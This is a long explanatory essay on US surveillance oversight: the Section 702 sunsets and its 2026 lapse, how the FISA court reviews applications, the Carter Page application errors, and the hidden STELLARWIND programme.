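Eight of the joint committees' 26 members, all Republicans, signed a minority report. They included Dick Cheney, then a congressman from Wyoming and the senior Republican on the House side. They argued that the Constitution makes the president chiefly responsible for foreign affairs, including dealings with foreign governments. In their view, Congress may refuse to pay for a policy, but it may not use its control of money to take away the president's constitutional powers. They did not think the Boland amendment covered the council's staff, and argued that even if it did, it could not have stopped Reagan or his aides from asking Saudi Arabia for help. They conceded that Reagan should have told Congress about the missiles sooner and that officials should not have misled it, but called the affair "mistakes in judgment, and nothing more".

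The minority's argument is partly reasonable. A president can surely tell a foreign king that he hopes the Contras survive, and Congress had changed its mind about them almost every year. But if a president may fight a war with donated money, refusing public money restrains only presidents who can't find donors. Reagan had also signed the ban without objecting that it was unconstitutional. Officials who thought they had the right to ignore it could have said so and argued the point in public, but they denied what they were doing. Three Republican senators rejected the minority's view and signed the majority report.

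Congress closed part of the gap in 1989, when it barred officials from trading American aid for a foreign government's help with something Congress had forbidden. The ban does not cover a foreign ruler who gives money out of general goodwill. The minority's argument also lasted beyond the Iran-Contra affair. In December 2005, when reporters asked Vice President Cheney about the limits of presidential power, he recommended the minority report to them.

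### What a sunset changes

Repealing a permanent power takes a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. If the power has a sunset, its supporters need the same approval to renew it. Opponents can block renewal with 41 senators or a majority of the House, and sometimes the power lapses because nobody can agree on new terms. Agencies therefore have to explain to Congress what they do with the power and offer concessions to keep it.

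What legislators know when they vote on renewing a power depends on who passes the information on. Before a 2011 vote to renew a power that the NSA was using to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, the Justice Department supplied a classified description of the programme for all members to read. The House Intelligence Committee did not tell the rest of the House that the description was available. Many members, including dozens of newcomers, voted for renewal without having read it.

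By the time the same power was next due to expire, on 1 June 2015, Edward Snowden had exposed the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. In May a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it. The House voted 338 to 88 to replace it with a system in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested particular ones with the FISA court's approval. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, wanted to renew the old law unchanged, but he could not find 60 votes even for a two-month extension, and the power lapsed at midnight on 31 May. Two days later the Senate passed the House bill by 67 to 32. Without the deadline, McConnell could have kept the old law in force by not holding a vote.

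In 2018 the NSA deleted the call records it had gathered under the replacement system, because phone companies had sent it some that it had no right to receive. It stopped using the system soon afterwards. Congress let the authority lapse in March 2020 and has not revived it, but few people in government were pushing hard to save it because the NSA had already given it up.

Section 702 has many more defenders. When it was due to expire at the end of 2023, Congress put a four-month extension into the annual defence bill. In April 2024 the House split 212 to 212 on requiring the FBI to get a warrant before searching the collected messages for Americans, so the proposal failed. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026) counts 56 changes in the law that passed. One of the main changes wrote the FBI's own approval rules for such searches into statute. The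 FBI reported 119,383 of these searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Much of the fall came before the law passed, while the FBI was trying to win renewal. The deadline probably helped, though the FISA court had also been pressing the FBI to improve.

Opponents of the programme also won a shorter extension. Earlier renewals had lasted more than five years (Marquis, 2025, *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*), but the 2024 law lasted two.

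### The lapse of 2026

The new deadline was 20 April 2026. On 17 March the FISA court approved the programme's certifications, its yearly packages of rules, for another twelve months. President Trump asked Congress to extend the law for 18 months without changes, citing the war with Iran, but members left for a two-week recess without agreeing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Leaves Contentious Spy Law on the Brink of Expiration* (2026). When they returned, House Speaker Mike Johnson sought a five-year extension with limited changes. Both this and the 18-month version failed, and Congress settled for a short extension to keep negotiating, according to SC Media, a cybersecurity news site.

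In late April the House passed a three-year renewal, which stalled in the Senate. A group of Republicans wanted a warrant requirement. Many Democrats who normally backed the programme turned against renewal after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official loyal to him, to run the intelligence director's office temporarily. In early June seven Senate Republicans voted to block debate on a bipartisan deal, according to *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done* (Bullis, 2026).

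On 11 June the House rejected another short extension. Nineteen Republicans and all but seven Democrats opposed it, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). The law expired the next day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described this as probably the first meaningful lapse in the programme's history, since the Senate had missed its 2024 deadline by only minutes.

Five days later Trump made renewal harder by announcing that he would not sign it unless Congress also passed the SAVE America Act, an unrelated bill on voter identification. A sunset gives leverage to everyone whose consent is needed for renewal, and they can use it on matters other than surveillance, as the Democrats had when they used theirs to oppose an appointment.

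### Why the surveillance continued

When Congress created Section 702 in 2008, it added a transition clause. Under that clause, any "order, authorization, or directive" in force when the law ends continues until its own expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court's approval in March therefore keeps the programme running until 17 March 2027. The clause also preserves the court's supervision and the legal protection for companies that hand over messages. A company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day, Michigan Public reported.

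Roll Call wrote in July that nobody had tested this theory in court. The Brennan Center says the FISA court settled it in 2008, when Yahoo refused to obey an order issued under a predecessor law that had since expired, and the court made it comply. That ruling concerned the earlier law's transition clause, and the appeals court upheld the result without discussing whether the FISA court still had jurisdiction. But the later law's clause is very similar, and Congress strengthened it after the Yahoo case, so a company that refused today would probably lose.

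### The attempt to use the defence bill

In November 2026 the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would endanger lives. Democrats had just won both chambers in the midterm elections, but the old Congress had several weeks left. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wants to attach renewal to the defence bill in that time, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to finish before January. He expects that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702".

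Ron Wyden opposes renewal in the outgoing Congress without major reforms, and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to achieving them. More than 25 civil society groups have objected to adding the measure to the defence bill during final negotiations, when members would have little chance to debate or amend it. Guariglia (2026), in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, makes the same objection to putting it in a government funding bill.

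This year's defence bill has been an awkward one to attach Section 702 to. According to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, the House passed its version in July by only 216 votes to 212, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before in protest at the war with Iran. Negotiators had not settled by 18 November whether to include Section 702. Faisal (2026) reported on 4 December, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that the final text could come out within days.

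### A real limit or a soft deadline?

What Congress did after the June deadline supports the view that the deadline had little force. Johnson had warned that about 65 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing depended on the programme, yet by mid-July members had moved on to other business. Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman, told Roll Call that the programme was "sort of dark, it's not really dark". Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union, which has long criticised the programme, told News From The States that he expected "no immediate consequences". The government can also repeat the manoeuvre by obtaining a new certification shortly before each sunset, which puts the true deadline up to a year after the one Congress voted for.

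But the March date should have real force, because once the certifications expire, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target it wants to monitor through American companies, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The programme had 349,823 targets in 2025. No court could process that many applications, and many of the targets would not meet the standard. The Republican committee chairmen Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley warned of a "potential significant gap" in collection, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program*. They also asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill it.

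An executive order might expand what the agencies collect abroad on their own, but it would be a poor substitute inside the United States, where FISA regulates this kind of surveillance. The companies would also have to agree to cooperate. North could evade the Boland amendment because foreign governments and private donors were willing to pay. Section 702 depends on American companies, which can be sued if they disclose customers' messages without legal authority. When their legal protection ends, their lawyers will have a reason to refuse, so a lapsed surveillance power is harder to evade than a spending ban.

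The extra months have also changed the bargaining. Supporters of earlier renewals could warn members that the programme would stop at midnight, which left little time to argue about warrants. That warning was no longer convincing after June. Himes's hurry suggests he thinks delay favours the reformers, but if Rounds gets his way, Congress will renew the law before they take their seats.

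## How the FISA court approves individual wiretaps

If Section 702 surveillance stops in March 2027, the government will have to rely on individual orders from the FISA court. The judge who considers each application hears only from the government, and nearly everything the court knows about a target comes from the agency requesting the wiretap.

The court issued 278 orders on individual applications in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The orders covered an estimated 606 targets, of whom 49 were US persons.

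### One application, step by step

Suppose an FBI agent suspects an American engineer of passing designs to a foreign intelligence service and wants to read her email and tap her phone. The agent writes up the facts and puts a document supporting each one into an accuracy file, called a Woods file after Michael Woods, the FBI lawyer who devised it in 2001. A Justice Department lawyer turns the facts into an application and questions the agent about any gaps.

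An FBI agent swears to the facts in the application. According to the Congressional Research Service, the application must also describe the communications the FBI wants and how it will limit what it keeps about Americans. A senior official, normally the FBI director when the target is an American, certifies that the FBI is seeking foreign intelligence and can't reasonably get it by ordinary means. The attorney general or a senior deputy must then approve the application.

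The government sends the court a near-final draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling. Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, described the court's review in a letter to the Senate (Walton (2013)). One of the court's own lawyers reads the draft, calls the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis of the draft's weaknesses for the duty judge. The chief justice selects the court's eleven judges from the federal trial courts, and they take turns spending a week on duty in Washington.

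The duty judge may be ready to approve the draft, or may ask for more facts, propose conditions or call a hearing. The department's lawyer and a witness from the agency, at minimum, attend any hearing, but nobody represents the engineer. The department can then revise the application, argue for it, file it unchanged or drop it.

An order against an American generally lasts up to 90 days. To continue the surveillance, the government must apply again, and the court keeps its lawyer's analysis and the judge's notes for whoever considers the renewal. In an emergency, the attorney general can start surveillance first and apply within seven days.

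To approve the application, the judge must find probable cause, which means roughly a fair probability, for two things:

- The target is a foreign power or an agent of one.
- A foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, each telephone, account or place that the government wants to monitor.

An American counts as a foreign power's agent only for certain conduct, such as knowingly gathering intelligence for it in secret in a way that may break the law, or preparing for terrorism. The court cannot base this finding solely on speech or other activities that the First Amendment protects.

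For an ordinary criminal wiretap, investigators must show probable cause that someone is committing a particular crime and that the tap will pick up communications about it. FISA doesn't require the second showing, so the FBI can tap the home telephone of a foreign power's agent even if she uses it only to call her mother. When the target is an American, the judge must also accept an executive branch official's certification that the tap seeks foreign intelligence, unless it is "clearly erroneous".

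### Is the court a rubber stamp?

The court refused almost nothing in its first 24 years, which is why critics have called it a rubber stamp. The older figures in the table come from *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance. The 2024 and 2025 figures are the court system's own counts.

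| Period | Applications | Modified | Refused in whole or part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–2002 | 15,247 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| 2003–2015 | 22,922 | 626 (3%) | 17 (0.07%) |
| *New counting method* | | | |
| 2016 | 1,485 | 310 (21%) | 34 (2%) |
| 2017 | 1,372 | 353 (26%) | 71 (5%) |
| 2018 | 1,142 | 245 (21%) | 67 (6%) |
| 2019 | 863 | 224 (26%) | 53 (6%) |
| 2020 | 489 | 121 (25%) | 34 (7%) |
| 2021 | 391 | 97 (25%) | 23 (6%) |
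| 2022 | 358 | 87 (24%) | 23 (6%) |
| 2023 | 363 | 78 (21%) | 14 (4%) |
| 2024 | 308 | 64 (21%) | 15 (5%) |
| 2025 | 257 | 82 (32%) | 18 (7%) |

Some of the early refusals were not real setbacks for the government. In 1981 the court rejected a request to search property because the Reagan administration had asked it to rule that it had no power over such searches, according to the Federal Judicial Center (2023). The table omits this refusal. One of the four refusals in 2003 lasted less than a day, until the government submitted amended orders (EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2017*).

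Walton replied to the critics that the old figures counted only final applications. By then the department had often fixed a weak request, or withdrawn it after learning that the judge would refuse. He had the court's staff track changes made in response to the court for three months in 2013. In a second letter, Walton (2013) reported that 24.4 percent of matters had changed in substance because of the court's questions or actions, though he conceded that what counted as a substantial change could be a matter of judgement.

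A 2015 law requires the court system to publish its own statistics on applications, including drafts that the government abandoned after a warning from the court. These statistics differ sharply from the Department of Justice's, which count only final applications. In 2025, the court approved all 250 requests for electronic surveillance and modified eight of them, according to the Department of Justice (2026). The court system reported that the court changed or refused 39 percent of the applications it received that year.

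A modification may not help the person under surveillance much. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts includes in its count of modifications cases where a judge shortened an order, corrected the description of a target or told the government to report back. In most of these, the surveillance still went ahead. The count leaves out cases in which the government only added facts to satisfy the judge, so it misses some of the court's influence. Complete refusals remain rare, with none in 2024 and three in 2025.

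In one recent public refusal, in January 2025, the court turned down an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique because the FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places it wanted to monitor. The application was probably held over from 2024, which would explain why the department's count for 2025 does not include it.

Walton also pointed out that judges rarely refuse ordinary criminal wiretaps. From 2008 to 2012 they did not authorise 5 of 13,593, or about one in 2,700. According to EPIC's table, the FISA court refused 3 of 8,387 applications in the same years, at least in part, or about one in 2,800. Judged by approval rate alone, the FISA court is no more of a rubber stamp than the judges who approve criminal wiretaps.

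The comparison is limited because defence lawyers can read the application for an ordinary wiretap and challenge it if the case goes to trial. FISA applications seldom face that challenge. ODNI reported that the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings in 2025 that it meant to use certain FISA information. Even then, the attorney general can swear that disclosure would harm national security, in which case the trial judge reviews the application without the defence. In 2014 a Chicago judge ordered the government to show an application to defence lawyers, but an appeals court reversed the order within months.

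An agent who exaggerates to the FISA court has much less to fear than one who exaggerates in a drug case and risks cross-examination. The statistics are good evidence that the court's staff and judges read applications closely, but that does not reveal whether the facts in them are true.

### Some 75 bad applications, and the wall

A court that hears only the government's side relies on the duty of candour, which obliges the government to tell the judge every material fact, including those that hurt its case. American lawyers' ethical rules impose this duty in any hearing without an opposing party, and the FISA court's rules require the government to correct a material misstatement or omission once it discovers one.

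In September 2000 the government admitted errors in some 75 applications connected with major terrorist attacks. In one, the FBI had told the court that a target was not under criminal investigation when he was. In another, agents had failed to mention the FBI's earlier relationship with a target. The judges barred one agent from swearing to applications before the court. The public learned about this only in August 2002, when senators released an opinion the court had written in May.

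Many of the errors concerned "the wall", a set of rules that separated intelligence investigations from criminal ones. The wall mattered to the court because prosecutors who could not meet the criminal standard might be tempted to use FISA instead. Lamberth (2002), in *In re All Matters Submitted to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, listed ways FISA allowed more than criminal law did, including simultaneous surveillance of an American's home, workplace, vehicles and computers. Under rules from 1995, prosecutors could advise the FBI on how to keep a prosecution possible, but could not direct the surveillance.

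The FBI did not always follow this rule. It told the court that separate squads in New York handled the two kinds of investigation, but the agents all belonged to one squad, and a single supervisor who oversaw both investigations decided what could pass between them.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress relaxed FISA to require only that foreign intelligence be "a significant purpose" of the surveillance, instead of "the purpose". The Justice Department then asked the court to remove most of the wall between intelligence investigators and prosecutors. The judges allowed them to share more information but still barred prosecutors from directing the surveillance. They also required the department to invite its intelligence lawyers to meetings between prosecutors and the FBI.

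The government appealed, for the first time in the court's history, and won. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review (2002) found no basis for the wall in FISA's text. An American counts as a foreign agent largely because of criminal conduct, so prosecuting a spy or a terrorist is one way to protect the country from him. Civil liberties groups had submitted opposing arguments, but the government was the only party to the case, and after winning it had no reason to appeal further.

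The wall between intelligence and criminal investigations had done real damage. In August 2001 an FBI agent in New York wanted to help look for Khalid al-Mihdhar, a known associate of al-Qaeda who had entered the United States. Colleagues told him he couldn't because he worked on criminal cases. Two weeks later al-Mihdhar helped hijack the airliner that hit the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the officials had misunderstood the rules, which did not forbid the agent to join the search. Cautious officials had treated the restriction as broader than it was, and a court can't easily see that kind of harm when it imposes conditions in secret.

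The FBI responded to the inaccurate applications mainly by introducing the accuracy file in April 2001. For most of the next two decades, no outsider systematically checked whether agents were keeping the files properly.

### The Carter Page applications

In October 2016 the FBI obtained an order to monitor Carter Page, who had advised Donald Trump's presidential campaign and whom it suspected of working with Russia. The court renewed the order three times in 2017. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications, with seven in the first and ten more in the renewals.

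The FBI presented Carter Page's contacts with Russian intelligence officers as suspicious. It did not tell the court that the CIA had approved him as a contact from 2008 to 2013, or that he had told the CIA about some of those same Russians. A Justice Department lawyer asked the FBI whether Page had a relationship with the CIA. An FBI agent replied that the relationship was old and fell outside the relevant period, and the lawyer left it out of the application.

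The question of Page's relationship with the CIA came up again before the last renewal. Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, inserted the words "not a source" into an email about it, and a colleague relied on the altered email. Clinesmith later pleaded guilty to making a false statement and received probation.

The applications also relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose research Trump's opponents funded. In January 2017 FBI officials interviewed Steele's main source, whose account cast serious doubt on parts of the reports. In the later renewals the FBI told the court that the source had been truthful and cooperative, but did not disclose that he had contradicted Steele.

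Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to seek the order, but he said nobody had given him a satisfactory explanation for the errors. The Justice Department conceded that at least the last two applications had lacked probable cause. The court's presiding judge wrote that the case called into question the reliability of other FBI applications. In March 2020 the court barred officials under investigation over the Page applications from preparing or presenting new ones.

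Four different judges had approved the surveillance, one for each application. They could not have found most of the problems, because the applications were internally consistent and the contrary evidence was in FBI files. Horowitz took about twenty months to find them, using more than a million documents and interviews with over a hundred people. The Justice Department's lawyers had a duty to be fully candid with the court, but they could pass on only what the FBI had told them.

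### What 29 files can show

To check whether the FBI had handled Page's case unusually badly, Horowitz's auditors looked at 29 other applications to monitor Americans, chosen from more than 700 that eight FBI field offices had submitted over five years. The FBI could not find the accuracy file for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or facts without proper support, with an average of about 20 each.

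In their final report in September 2021, the auditors counted more than 400 failures to follow the accuracy procedure in the 29 applications. The FBI had meanwhile checked its files for over 7,000 applications since 2015 and found that at least 183 applications had a missing or incomplete file.

The court ordered the Justice Department to assess how much these errors mattered. In the summer of 2020 the department reported two material errors, those that bore on probable cause, and said that neither had invalidated an order. By its final report, it had counted 209 errors and considered four of them material. This is much more reassuring than the first headlines, since a wrong date or a missing photocopy does not put an innocent person under surveillance, although the department was assessing applications that its own lawyers had filed.

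Even a perfect result would have left a lot of room for doubt. Suppose none of the 29 contained an error serious enough to sink the application. If a share *p* of all applications had such an error, the chance of drawing 29 clean ones at random would be

(1 − *p*)²⁹.

| True rate of serious error | Chance that all 29 are clean |
|---|---|
| 2% | 56% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 4.7% |

Statisticians commonly rule out a rate only when it would produce the observed result less than one time in twenty. By that standard, 29 clean files would narrowly rule out a rate of 10 percent, but not 9 percent, which is 63 of 700 applications. The auditors would have needed about 300 clean files to rule out a rate of 1 percent.

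The real sample supports even less than this calculation suggests. The auditors chose the files by judgement, not at random, so the calculation is only a guide. They also compared each application with its accuracy file. This comparison can reveal unsupported statements, but not facts that the agent left out of both. The worst problems in the Page applications were omissions, and an application could leave out the target's work for the CIA and still have an accuracy file that supported every statement in it.

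### Outside advocates

Since 2015 the court has been able to hear another view from outside experts, called *amici curiae* or friends of the court. It keeps a panel of at least five, several of them former government lawyers. The court must appoint one of these experts when an application raises a novel or significant question of law, unless it finds that doing so would not be appropriate. The expert may argue for privacy, explain a technology, or both.

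The court rarely uses the advocates for individual wiretaps. In 2024 the FISA court and its court of review appointed five people a total of seven times, while the FISA court received 352 applications of all kinds. Some appointments concern the yearly certifications for whole programmes instead of a single target. The advocates may still matter in the cases they join. One took part in the case that led to the January 2025 refusal, although the published summary doesn't show whether the advocate's arguments persuaded the judge.

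No advocate took part in the Page case, which seemed to raise no new legal question. In May 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to bring advocates into more cases, including those involving political candidates, and to give them more access to documents. The bill never became law because the House and Senate didn't agree on a final version. The idea was sensible, but an advocate would have needed the FBI's case file, not just the application, to find the omissions that the four judges missed.

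### Changes since the Page report

The April 2024 law that renewed Section 702 also changed the rules for individual applications, and several of the changes responded to the Page case. According to ODNI, the same judge must now generally hear every renewal of an order against an American. The government must summarise what the earlier surveillance found, so the judge can question why it should continue if it has produced little. Applicants must certify that an application is accurate and complete, and must include information that might clear the target. They may not rely on press reports or political research without identifying the source and corroborating the information. Employees who deliberately mislead the court face suspension without pay or dismissal.

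Agents also apply far less often now. The court received 1,372 applications for surveillance and searches in 2017 and 257 in 2025. Wariness after the Page report may explain some of the decline, but Horowitz did not release that report until December 2019, and applications had already fallen by more than a third by the end of that year. Fewer applications give the court more time for each one, but they could also mean that agents are leaving some real spies alone.

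The new rules increase the penalty for misleading the court more than they increase the chance of being caught, since an agent willing to hide a fact can also sign a false certification. The Justice Department has also tried to improve detection by checking some applications against the wider case file for facts that agents left out. But the reviewers still work for the department that files the applications, and the target still has no one to tell the court what is missing.

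## Programmes hidden from overseers and exposed by leaks

The FBI misled the FISA court when it applied for an order to monitor Carter Page. Under an earlier programme, codenamed STELLARWIND, the NSA monitored some people inside the United States without applying for orders. President George W. Bush secretly told it to do so on 4 October 2001. The NSA intercepted international calls and emails when it believed that one party had links to terrorism. It also collected metadata in bulk, which showed who had contacted whom and when, but not what they said.

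Most of what the public knows about the President's Surveillance Program comes from the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009), whose inquiry Congress had ordered in 2008. They conducted about 200 interviews, though several central figures declined or did not reply. The full report stayed classified until April 2015, when the government released a heavily redacted version after *The New York Times* sued for it.

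### An order drafted by the vice president's lawyer

Michael Hayden, then the NSA's director, thought FISA was too slow for tracking terrorists. In an emergency the attorney general could authorise 72 hours of surveillance before going to the court, but he first had to be satisfied that the case would meet the court's standard. Vice President Cheney told Hayden to work out a solution with Cheney's lawyer, David Addington, who drafted the president's order. According to Hayden, nobody else at the NSA helped with the drafting, including its general counsel. The first version was broad enough to cover calls entirely within the United States. Hayden said he did not realise this until Addington raised it, and that he then told Addington the NSA would not collect such calls.

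The administration could instead have asked Congress for the power to order surveillance without the FISA court's approval. In the days after the attacks, the House Intelligence Committee sought the NSA's help with an amendment to FISA that would give the president that power. On 20 September the NSA's general counsel asked Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, whether the idea had merit. The inspectors general found no record of a reply.

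Each order lasted 30 to 60 days, and Bush had signed 43 of them by December 2006. Before each renewal, intelligence analysts wrote a memo on the terrorist threat. The White House supplied the closing paragraph, which recommended the surveillance. If a draft made too weak a case, the CIA's acting general counsel, John Rizzo, asked for a revision or more information about threats. The memos did not routinely assess whether the programme was useful. The deadlines were a weak check because the people who decided on renewal had started the programme.

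### Who knew, and what they could read

| Overseer | First told | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| NSA's general counsel | October 2001 | The Justice Department's 2001 legal opinion |
| Leaders of the intelligence committees | October 2001 | Most of their colleagues, who learned of it from the press |
| CIA's acting general counsel | December 2001 | The legal opinions, until July 2004 |
| FISA court | January 2002 | Every judge but the presiding one, until January 2006 |
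| NSA's inspector general | August 2002 | The 2001 legal opinion |
| Deputy attorney general | Early 2004 | His predecessor, who never learned of the programme |

The White House decided which overseers to clear. Hayden could clear operational staff at the NSA, the CIA and the FBI himself, but he needed White House approval to clear members of Congress, judges and his own inspector general. He recalled having to "make a case" for clearing the inspector general.

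Hayden and his successor had given 49 briefings to members of Congress and their staff by January 2007. Hayden said that nobody at the briefings ever suggested stopping the programme. But most of the early briefings went to a few leaders, and one of them, Senator Rockefeller, wrote in a handwritten letter in 2003 that he felt unable to judge what he had heard.

The FISA court learned of the programme partly because James Baker, the Justice Department lawyer who ran the office that prepares FISA applications, noticed "strange, unattributed" language in one of them. The administration then cleared him for access to the programme and briefed Royce Lamberth, the court's presiding judge. Lamberth wanted to see every application that used information from the programme, so the department filed those with him alone. His successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, had the department remove such information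 from applications. When she asked about the president's authority, she was allowed to read a letter on the subject at the White House but not to keep it.

This arrangement required Baker to ask his lawyers to change their applications without telling them why. He told them they did not have to sign anything that made them uncomfortable. Kollar-Kotelly asked the administration to clear more judges, without success. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the court and Baker's office had effectively become part of the programme's operations. As presiding judge, Kollar-Kotelly was managing the programme's effects on her court's work, but nobody had asked her to rule on whether the programme was legal.

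### The legal case for the programme

Until May 2003 a single lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, advised the government on whether the programme was legal. The office's opinions normally bind the executive branch, and colleagues normally review them before they go out, but Yoo's supervisor never learned of the programme. Yoo wrote his first opinion directly on the programme in November 2001, four weeks after it began. He argued that Congress could not restrict the president's power to conduct searches that protect national security, and that FISA was therefore only a "safe harbor", a procedure the president could use if he wished.

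Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the first order on the day he learned of the programme, though no law required him to. Gonzales told the inspectors general that the certification helped reassure the NSA, and that for "purely political considerations" it would also be useful if Congress or an inspector general ever investigated.

The administration later developed a better argument, which it published in January 2006. A week after the attacks, Congress had passed a resolution authorising the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. The administration argued that this covered the surveillance, because armies have always intercepted enemy messages, and that FISA allowed surveillance authorised by another statute. It had some support from the courts. In 2002 the court that hears appeals from the FISA court had remarked that it took for granted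 that presidents had their own power to conduct foreign intelligence searches, and that FISA could not encroach on it. In 2004 the Supreme Court accepted that the resolution allowed the military to detain an American captured in battle, though the text did not mention detention.

The main difficulty is FISA's own text, which let the president conduct surveillance without a court order for only 15 days after Congress declared war. It is hard to believe that a resolution that did not mention surveillance extended this to five years. Yoo's opinions did not address the provision. Gonzales also weakened the argument in December 2005, when he told reporters that members of Congress had advised the administration that amending FISA would be difficult, if not impossible. This suggests that Congress had not already granted the power in the resolution.

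### March 2004

After Yoo left, two other Justice Department lawyers, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, read his opinions and found that they did not accurately describe what the NSA was collecting. Although Goldsmith ran the Office of Legal Counsel, Philbin had to explain to Addington why Goldsmith should know about the programme. When Goldsmith asked to bring in James Comey, the deputy attorney general, Addington and Gonzales resisted for weeks.

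In early March 2004 the three lawyers told the White House that they could not support part of the programme. The published report blacks out which part, but The Week's *How the NSA won its war* identifies it as the bulk collection of internet data. Ashcroft agreed with Comey over lunch on 4 March. Three hours later Ashcroft fell ill, and Comey took over his powers.

On 10 March, the day before the order was due to expire, Cheney and other officials met congressional leaders in the White House without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. Gonzales said the leaders agreed that the programme should continue, but several Democrats who attended have disputed his account. That evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, took the renewal to Ashcroft in intensive care. Comey had hurried there ahead of them with Goldsmith and Philbin. Ashcroft told Gonzales and Card that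 he was not the attorney general and pointed to Comey.

Bush signed the order the next morning, and Gonzales certified it in the attorney general's place. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, considered resigning, and Mueller drafted a letter by hand. On 12 March Bush spoke to Comey and then to Mueller. Comey thought the president's staff had not fully informed Bush of the department's objections, although the staff had known about them for weeks. A week later Bush modified the order. According to The Week, the internet collection continued only after the government added further restrictions to satisfy Comey.

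The dispute is the clearest case of anyone restraining the programme before it became public. Bush's own appointees did so, and they succeeded because they were ready to resign together. Chance also played a large part, since the flaws came to light only after Yoo changed jobs. Congress heard little about the dispute. Gonzales, by then attorney general, testified in 2006 and 2007 that it had concerned other activities. The Justice Department's inspector general later called this testimony inaccurate and misleading, though not deliberately so.

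### What the surveillance achieved

The FBI examined a sample of the leads it had received from the programme between October 2001 and December 2005. It judged 1.2 percent of them significant, meaning that they had helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspect or recruit an informant. A second study, covering leads from August 2004 to January 2006, found no significant leads.

Mueller told the inspectors general that he would not dismiss the programme just because few of its leads were useful, and Hayden thought the surveillance had helped show that fewer terrorist cells were hiding in the United States than officials had feared. But even when a lead failed, agents had looked up the owner of a telephone number in databases and sometimes interviewed the person, and the FBI generally kept the information after closing the lead.

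The CIA never systematically measured the programme's value, and officials at different agencies tended to cite the same few successes. Roll Call's *Declassified report questions value of warrantless wiretaps* (2015) noted that secrecy was partly to blame for the disappointing results, because very few of the CIA analysts who might have used the information knew where it came from. The same restrictions kept overseers away from the programme.

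The NSA's inspector general found no intentional misuse. After checking a random sample in 2006, he was 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of the American telephone numbers and email addresses on the target list had links to al-Qaeda, its associates or other terrorist threats. He could check whether the NSA followed the president's orders, which it seems mostly to have done, but he could not read the 2001 legal opinion justifying them.

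### How it moved to the court

| Part of the programme | First court order |
|---|---|
| Internet metadata | July 2004 |
| Telephone metadata | May 2006 |
| Content of calls and emails | January 2007 |

The administration moved the programme to the FISA court in stages. The dispute inside the Justice Department led to the first order. The inspectors general found that the timing of the second order depended mainly on outside events, beginning with a December 2005 newspaper article that revealed part of the programme.

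In the third order, a judge let NSA officials decide which foreign telephone numbers and email addresses met the legal standard. When the government applied to renew the order in March 2007, another judge ruled that FISA required the court to make this decision. The number of foreign targets fell sharply, and the administration asked Congress for new legislation. Congress passed a temporary law that August and then Section 702 in 2008. According to the inspectors general, the new legislation gave the government broader powers than the secret programme had.

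### Three disclosures in the press

In 1974 Seymour Hersh of *The New York Times* revealed both the CIA's campaign in Chile and its spying on Americans at home. According to The Nation's *How the Powerful Derail Accountability*, some 400 bills on intelligence oversight had failed since 1947. Within four years of Hersh's articles, Congress had set up two permanent intelligence committees and the FISA court. Watergate had already made Congress more willing to confront a president, so the articles were not the only cause, but little had changed while a few senior members knew the same facts in private.

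James Risen, a reporter at The New York Times, asked the CIA about STELLARWIND in October 2004, a few weeks before the presidential election. Senior officials told the newspaper that an article would expose effective tools against terrorism, and it held the story until 16 December 2005. The CIA's inspector general wrote that Risen and his editor had agreed to wait until other news organisations were preparing their own stories. According to The Intercept (2014), however, the newspaper published because Risen was about to reveal the programme in a book. Risen's co-author, Eric Lichtblau, said that Risen "had a gun to their head".

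The next day Bush acknowledged the interception of calls and messages, but not the bulk collection of metadata. In January the administration briefed the rest of the FISA court. When *USA Today* reported in May 2006 that the NSA was gathering Americans' telephone records, the government would not confirm it and two of the companies named denied taking part. Congress responded to the disclosures mainly by making the surveillance legal. In 2008 it also protected the telephone companies from lawsuits over their help.

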